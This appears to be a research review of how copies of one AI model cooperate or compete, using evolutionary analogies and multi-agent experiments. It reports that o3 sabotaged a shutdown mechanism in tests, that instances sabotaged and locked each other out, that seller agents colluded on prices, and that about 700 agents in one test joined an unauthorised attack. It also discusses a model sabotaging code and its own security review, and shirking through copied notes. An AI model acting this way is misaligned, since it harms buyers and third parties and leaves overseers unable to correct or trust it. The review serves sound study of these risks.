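Some systems let instances keep notes, prompts or procedures that have worked before. If the operator copies the notes of the most successful instances to new instances, all three conditions for cheating can hold. The weights are still identical, but a new note that makes an instance shirk acts like a new mutation, because the instance's teammates don't have it.

For example, suppose instances fix software faults in teams, and the operator counts the faults each one closes. An instance with notes to take the easy faults and leave the hard ones to others will close more. If each round of copying raises the ratio of instances with these notes to instances without them by 25%, the notes will spread from 1% of instances to more than half in 21 rounds, while the hard faults pile up.

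The operator could instead get the same effect as a single-cell bottleneck by selecting whole teams by their total output and starting each new team from one member's notes. Shirkers would then end up in teams of shirkers, with no teammates to fix the hard faults, and the operator would stop copying their notes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguish two ways in which AI systems might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. According to a press release from the research network HUN-REN, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. An instance that discovered that easy faults are rewarded could write this down at once, and the note could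 pass to instances that had not discovered it themselves.

The release recommends complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Control alone would not prevent the shirking in the example, because the operator already controls reproduction and is selecting for the wrong thing.

### Separate training and separate rewards

Developers can also fine-tune one model, or train it further, separately for different customers. Each version then has its own weights, which all its copies inherit. If the versions never work together, they only compete for customers. If they work together, they may clash as the separately evolved *Myxococcus* lines did, although neither has adapted to exploit the other. For example, one version might have learned to mark doubtful figures with an asterisk, while the other reads an asterisk as "checked".

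Models with a common origin can differ in their aims as well as their habits. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system, points out that fine-tuning can produce very different characters from one base model. The same weights that support a polite, helpful assistant could also support a sneaky one.

A single set of weights can also learn to work against itself. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a game in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward, and in this game it adjusts each player's moves using only that player's reward.

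Suppose that a move earns red 3 points and costs green 5. Training on red's reward makes the move more likely. If both rewards counted equally, the total would be −2, and training would make the move less likely. More generally, if green's reward counts for a fraction *w* of red's, training favours the move as long as

3 − 5*w* > 0

which means that *w* must be below 0.6. In this example, *w* does the work that relatedness does in Hamilton's rule. But the designer chooses *w*, and the fact that red and green share all their weights doesn't affect it.

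None of these players is a mutant. Any copy playing red would make the same move, so the first condition for cheating is not met. Yet copies will exploit each other whenever they play different colours. In a pure clone, where relatedness is 1, selection should not favour such a move.

### Which kind of sameness matters

*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes several kinds of sameness that people often confuse. The table pairs the main ones with the conflicts they seem likely to prevent or allow. These pairings are inferences, since the post is mainly about collusion.

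| What two instances share | Trouble it makes less likely | Trouble that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cheating by a mutant version | Opposed tasks, or notes that differ |
| Context | Misunderstandings about the task | Separate rewards for different roles |
| Memory | Plans that drift apart | Opposed instructions |
| Reward | Gains at each other's expense | Poor coordination |
| Role in training | Incompatible habits | Competition for the same prize |

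Two instances can share weights, a role or a reward without sharing all three. Developers could have Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, take turns in a conversation and train them as a single player. The two models would have different weights but the same reward. In a debate between two copies of one model, the debaters have the same weights and role, but each wins only if the other loses.

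The red, blue and green players also share activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. Unless the developers block part of the training signal, training shapes most of this shared processing to help all three players, even though each player's final moves serve only its own reward. The same network can therefore be cooperative at one stage of its computation and competitive at another.

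Too much unity can also be a problem, because people who use one copy to check another want the two to disagree when something is wrong. Suppose a model writes some code and then reviews it for security flaws in the same context. If its activations on the original request contain a signal to sabotage the work, it can use that signal in both the writing and the review. Putting a new instruction at the start of the context for the review changes the activations, but the writer and the reviewer still have the same weights.

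### Goals that refer to the self

The cells of a pure clone have the same interests because they share genes. Copies of an AI model share weights, but this aligns their goals only if those goals mean the same thing in every instance. "Cure malaria" meets this condition, but "finish my task" does not, because "my" refers to a different task in each instance.

Copies devoted to one impersonal cause would agree about which outcomes are better, but copies that each wanted everything for themselves would not. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) compares the selfish copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". The nationalists' beliefs are worded identically, but they take opposite sides.

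*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls a goal indexical if it is achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might aim to be the one that helps the user, rather than just to ensure that the user gets help. Copies with such goals would be separate agents, each indifferent to the others' success.

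They illustrate the difference with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free, so the law has to treat them as one. The twins are genetically identical in both cases, so their genes don't determine how many agents there are.

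*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes how self-interested copies can also arise by accident, for example when someone moves a program to another computer and forgets to delete the original. The survey finds that such copies can come into conflict unless both calculate identical rewards from the same shared facts. Copies would meet this condition if each were rewarded for every fault the team fixed, rather than only for those it fixed itself.

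Copies of a model can work against each other even if training has given them no selfish goals. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out that one AI is very unlikely to be fully aligned with two people, because the people's wishes will conflict at least in part. If the buyer and seller of a car each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, every extra pound for the seller is a pound less for the buyer. Neither copy is cheating, and swapping them would change nothing, because the conflict comes from the roles they were assigned. Their shared weights may still limit how they compete, for instance if training has made both unwilling to lie.

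*Scheming AIs* (2023) leaves open whether models acquire self-referring goals without such an assignment. It observes that a model might care only about results in the world, and not about which copy achieves them. Training also often runs copies of a model on different groups of computers, sometimes within a single episode, which presumably gives the model little reason to favour a particular copy. But training usually rewards a model for what it does in one episode, regardless of its success in others, so it may never learn to help other instances.

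Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that they were the only copy and would never run again after being shut down. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the models were also told that the shutdown would be permanent, which could explain the increase without any concern for copies.

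### The case for cohesion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The copies are emulations, hypothetical computer models that reproduce human brains accurately enough to do people's work. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects.

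In this argument, the group saves the state of an emulation at its most productive moment and tests copies of it for loyalty, using staged situations and direct observation of the software. Every later copy made from that saved state starts with the motives that passed the tests. Experience could still change those motives, so each copy agrees to be deleted after a short time and replaced with a fresh one. The saved state resembles a germ line, and the working copies resemble soma.

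Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other. If A is about to become B and C and cares about both equally, A does best if B and C each care about both equally too. Shulman expects cheap copying to drive wages down to the cost of computing power. A group that could freely replace tired or distracted copies would then outbid emulations that refused deletion.

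The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with identical values may still coordinate badly. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may also be hard to merge into one mind with all their skills, and constantly returning to one saved version could greatly reduce innovation. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more efficiently. But he accepts that copies of one intensely trained worker would agree on values more easily and coordinate somewhat better. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations in which most copies are temporary and whole teams are usually copied together.

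Shulman's method is easier to apply to AI models than to emulations of people, because deleting a context already returns an instance to its saved weights. Hanson's objection also applies, because an instance that forgets everything can't build on what it learned. Shulman allows for new saved states after useful learning, but each would need fresh tests, since every later copy would also inherit any change in loyalty.

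Copies might also cooperate without valuing each other. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because each hand's controller knows too much about the other. Similarly, an AI that expects a system like itself to cooperate might take this as evidence that it will cooperate too, and then do so. *Impossibility Results in AI* cautions that this reasoning requires simple games and exactly the same conditions. Copies with different clients are the most likely to conflict, but their conditions differ, so the argument is weaker for them.

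Arbel and colleagues propose using law to encourage cohesion. Groups of AIs would run companies that own money and computing power, and the AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with others that had the same goals. Companies whose AIs chose badly would lose their resources and fail. The proposal depends on selection between groups, so if companies seldom failed, they might become less united, much as the *Pseudomonas* mats seemed to decline when few lines died.

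### The case for divergence

Hendrycks expects variation among AIs to grow as users adapt agents to their own purposes and some companies loosen the rules for them. Agents that are useful, appear useful or are hard to switch off will tend to last and spread. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Many generations could pass within minutes, so even small inherited advantages could soon matter.

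Hendrycks's argument is mainly about conflict between AIs and humans. He also expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another, because they are far more similar to each other than to people. By that reasoning, exact copies should be united. His argument gives reason to expect conflict among copies only after they have acquired differences that later versions keep, as they could in the arrangements with copied notes or separate fine-tuning.

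Hendrycks's account of delegation applies to exact copies too. The US Department of Agriculture once ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that divided a project among its copies could make the same mistake by telling one to cut costs and another to add safeguards. He adds that agents given such tasks may try to preserve themselves or gain influence. Even if the copies agreed completely, they might not succeed, since a group can produce a result that none of its members wants. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, neighbourhoods become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity.

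How a model treats its copies may depend on what it regards as itself. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) compares two philosophical views. On the first, a candidate mind is a stretch of a single running instance during which the persona stays the same. On the second, stretches of the same model with the same persona belong to the same candidate mind, even across instances. A model that acted on the first view might treat another copy's task as someone else's, but under the second it might treat the task as its own.

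The paper also describes research that distinguishes six possible boundaries for an AI's self, including its weights, a single instance, a collective and a character. The researchers tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. If it does, an instruction could change how united copies are without changing their weights, whereas no signal can change how closely two cells are related.

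## How instances of one model have behaved towards each other

Most experiments on cooperation between AI agents use simple games in which each player gains by leaving the effort to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. In a public goods game, players put points into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

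Not every study about copies had copies playing. In some, researchers only told a model that its partner was similar or identical to it.

### A partner that thinks alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models one round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximize its points and said that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100%. Two cooperators earned 2 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 3 while its partner earned nothing. In the main test, the models were told the percentage but did not play against actual copies.

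When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of trials at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose largely at random.

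A short calculation accounts for much of what the six models did. Cooperating in this game costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Suppose that a similar partner makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. Cooperating then pays if

2*s* > 1

which means that *s* must be above one half. This is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable to the partner, the calculated threshold fell to 20% or less, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time from similarities of 10 to 30% upwards.

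The models' cooperation resembles kin selection only in its arithmetic. Helping a relative reproduce can spread the helper's genes, but these models hardly ever mentioned the partner's welfare in their written reasoning. They cooperated to raise their own scores, because they expected the partner's choice to match theirs. Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini sometimes reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if both players reason alike and defecting is better for each, both will defect.

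Small changes in the test also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the partners differed, Haiku never cooperated and Gemma did so only at a difference of 0%. In a public goods game with three players, only Gemini still cooperated often. Gemini and Haiku even cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Kundu and colleagues also cite research in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the partner was the same model.

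### A partner with the same name

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told some models that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing against "another AI agent". The models played a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. With two players, each contributed point returned only 0.8 to its contributor, so a player always earned more by keeping it.

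In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so the claim that models faced themselves was false. The researchers also told each player to prioritize either collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules.

In the first study, telling a model that its opponent was itself changed its average contribution by at most about 4 points, and the direction depended on the instructions. All four models gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less when both players were told to serve the collective, and 2.0 to 3.3 points more when both were told to serve themselves. With neutral instructions, the change was about half a point or less. Naming the opponent therefore mostly weakened the effect of the instructions instead of making models more generous. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped reminding models each round whom they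 faced. Naming the opponent then changed no average contribution by more than 1.3 points.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instructions. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing against itself, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 more. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 more, but Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier and gave less. Across the four models and three sets of instructions, seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, but none of GPT-4o's were.

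The players in the third study were copies whether or not the researchers told them so. The differences in their behaviour therefore measure the effect of what they were told, and can't show whether copies cooperate more than different models do.

### Identical players in teams

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma among six instances of one model. Their prompts differed only in details such as player number, team and past games. The prompts called the two choices "action a" and "action b", so that the word "cooperate" would not influence the players. Every five rounds, each agent wrote a plan, criticized it and revised it.

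In one type of tournament, each agent played all the others, and its goal was the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only members of the other team. A third type combined both goals, and agents played teammates as well as opponents.

| Model | Personal goal | Team goal | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
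| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of cooperative choices. Instances of two of the three models defected in most rounds of every tournament, despite having identical weights and nearly identical prompts. The stated goal probably contributed, because only one of six players can have the highest personal score. A player pursuing it has to hold the others back as well as earn points.

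Tonini and Galke conclude that rivalry between teams, combined with repeated play, makes agents more cooperative. The results for Qwen3 and Phi4 fit this conclusion, but the comparison is uneven because six of the 15 matches in the tournaments with both goals were between teammates, while those with only a team goal had none. Much of the increase in cooperation came from within teams. Cogito cooperated most overall but understood the game least well when questioned about it, so its cooperation may not have been strategic.

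### Longer memories

A longer shared history can also turn copies against each other. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three instances of one model play four games for up to 500 rounds. After each round the game had a 99% chance of continuing, and the prompt told the players to aim for the highest long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

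Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The table gives cooperation rates in two of the games when players could see two or 80 past rounds.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds | Public goods, 2 rounds | Public goods, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
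| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 100% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to what the histories contained. If one player defects and another retaliates, both moves stay visible for many rounds and make further retaliation more likely. They tested this in a game where players decide whether to trust each other. They kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

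The experimenters also paired instances that could see 80 past rounds with instances that could see only two. The instance with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Copies with the same weights thus contributed unequally because their contexts differed. The longer memory was not a heritable cheating trait, though, since the experimenters assigned it and no instance passed it on.

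Models often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning. Given an 80-round history in one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time if it answered immediately, but only 7% of the time if it reasoned first. The content of the reasoning also mattered. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation with an 80-round history rose to 96% or more in all four games.

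### Free riders and the price of helping

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found more free riding among models trained to reason at length before answering. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. They apparently all ran on the same model, since the paper reports results for one model at a time. The prompts gave the agents no goal. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

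OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, and o1-preview did so in 51%, though the o1-preview result comes from a single run. None of the four conventional models ever contributed so little, and Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning did not always lead to free riding, since one version of o3-mini never contributed 5 tokens or fewer and mostly gave a fixed, middling amount.

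The o1-mini agents varied in how much they contributed, giving 15 tokens or more in 24% of cases, so some instances were probably free riding on others' contributions at times. Free riding did not benefit the group. The agents earned about 40 tokens each per round, the same as if nobody had contributed, compared with 52 if everyone had given everything.

All the models preferred rewarding contributors to punishing free riders, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Policing in this game was therefore much gentler than in a clonal ant colony, even where free riding was common.

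These models are now old, but two newer ones also helped less often when helping required more points. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could either answer a question for its own reward or give up points to discover a hidden danger facing another agent and post a warning. The results for each model suggest that both agents ran on it. As the points required to discover the danger rose from 0.15 to 0.40, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that chose to discover it fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 100% when discovery required no points to 13.3% when it required the most.

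Malenfant then replaced the partner with a fixed script and varied the helper's share of the team's reward. If *a* is that share and *k* is the price, helping pays for the helper when

*a* > 0.35 + *k*

The 0.35 is the reward the agent gives up by not answering its own question. Sol's behaviour switched almost exactly at this threshold. Opus helped in 46% of the cases where helping lowered its own reward, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, they gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. How much a model helps therefore depends on its training as well as on its share of the reward. Malenfant's results with a scripted partner show that models may accept a lower reward to help even when the partner is not a copy.

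### Copies at work

Instances that try to cooperate still have to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 instances of one model looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The instances had the same prompt and separate virtual machines, shared a forum, and reviewed one another's findings.

These agents mostly divided the work. Although they started out the same, they built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. A group of Claude Mythos Preview instances found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Independent instances, each assigned to part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent instances to search. Within the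 core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so they complemented each other.

A missed flaw did not spoil anyone else's work in this test, so Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 instances to build a computer game together over 12 hours. The instances often interfered with each other's work. In groups of 80, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. Many proposals conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

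Instances also duplicated one another's work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. Agents that shared a job queue flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117.

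In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Every agent's score fell and none gained at another's expense, so this was not cheating.

### Conflicting orders and unwanted harmony

The most open conflict came from instructions that could not all be carried out. Anthropic gave three instances of one model the same program to rewrite, but told each to use a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out.

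Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one instance shutting the others out or with no settlement. Some instances apologized, undid what they had done and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest between the programs and the losers gave up their assignments. Having identical weights did not prevent conflict between the instances in a run, but which model they shared strongly affected how the conflict ended.

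Cooperation can be a problem too. In another test, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices through a public list. This coordination benefited the sellers at the buyers' expense.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Most of the activity probably came from instances of one internal model, since Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title names it as the main model and attributes only about 5% of the activity to another. This suggests that instances of one model can cooperate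 without serving the people who oversee them. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* describes an experiment in which agents acted to keep other agents from being deleted, though critics suspect that the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

### Training copies against each other

Most of these studies used short games with stated payoffs, and many told the models to maximize points. A model that defects under those instructions may simply be following them, and may treat its copies differently in ordinary work. The experiments also had little or no inheritance. Agents could remember earlier rounds or share messages, but a high score did not make an instance's notes or habits more common among later instances.

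*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, simulates selection only after play has finished. Models play one another in every combination, and a calculation then increases the share of higher-scoring models over 1,000 steps. This estimates which models would spread, but no model changes how it plays, and the competitors are different models rather than instances of one.

Training comes closer to inheritance, because it changes the weights that later copies receive. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by having each play against itself, or sometimes against an earlier version of itself. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let players exchange messages. Training rewarded each player only for its own score.

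The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average rewards fell to the level that greedy play produces. As in the game with red, blue and green players, training favoured gains at the other player's expense even though the players shared weights.

A different training method, which also took account of how a player's moves affected its opponent, avoided this outcome. It strengthened moves that helped the opponent if the player had been doing well. Models trained this way earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy players.

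Greedy training also produced agents that could exploit a more cooperative model, GPT-OSS-120B, much as the broth-grown *Myxococcus* strains could exploit cooperators. The closest AI equivalent of mixing a mutant with its parent strain would be to pair a greedily trained model with the same model from before that training, and then copy whichever scored higher.
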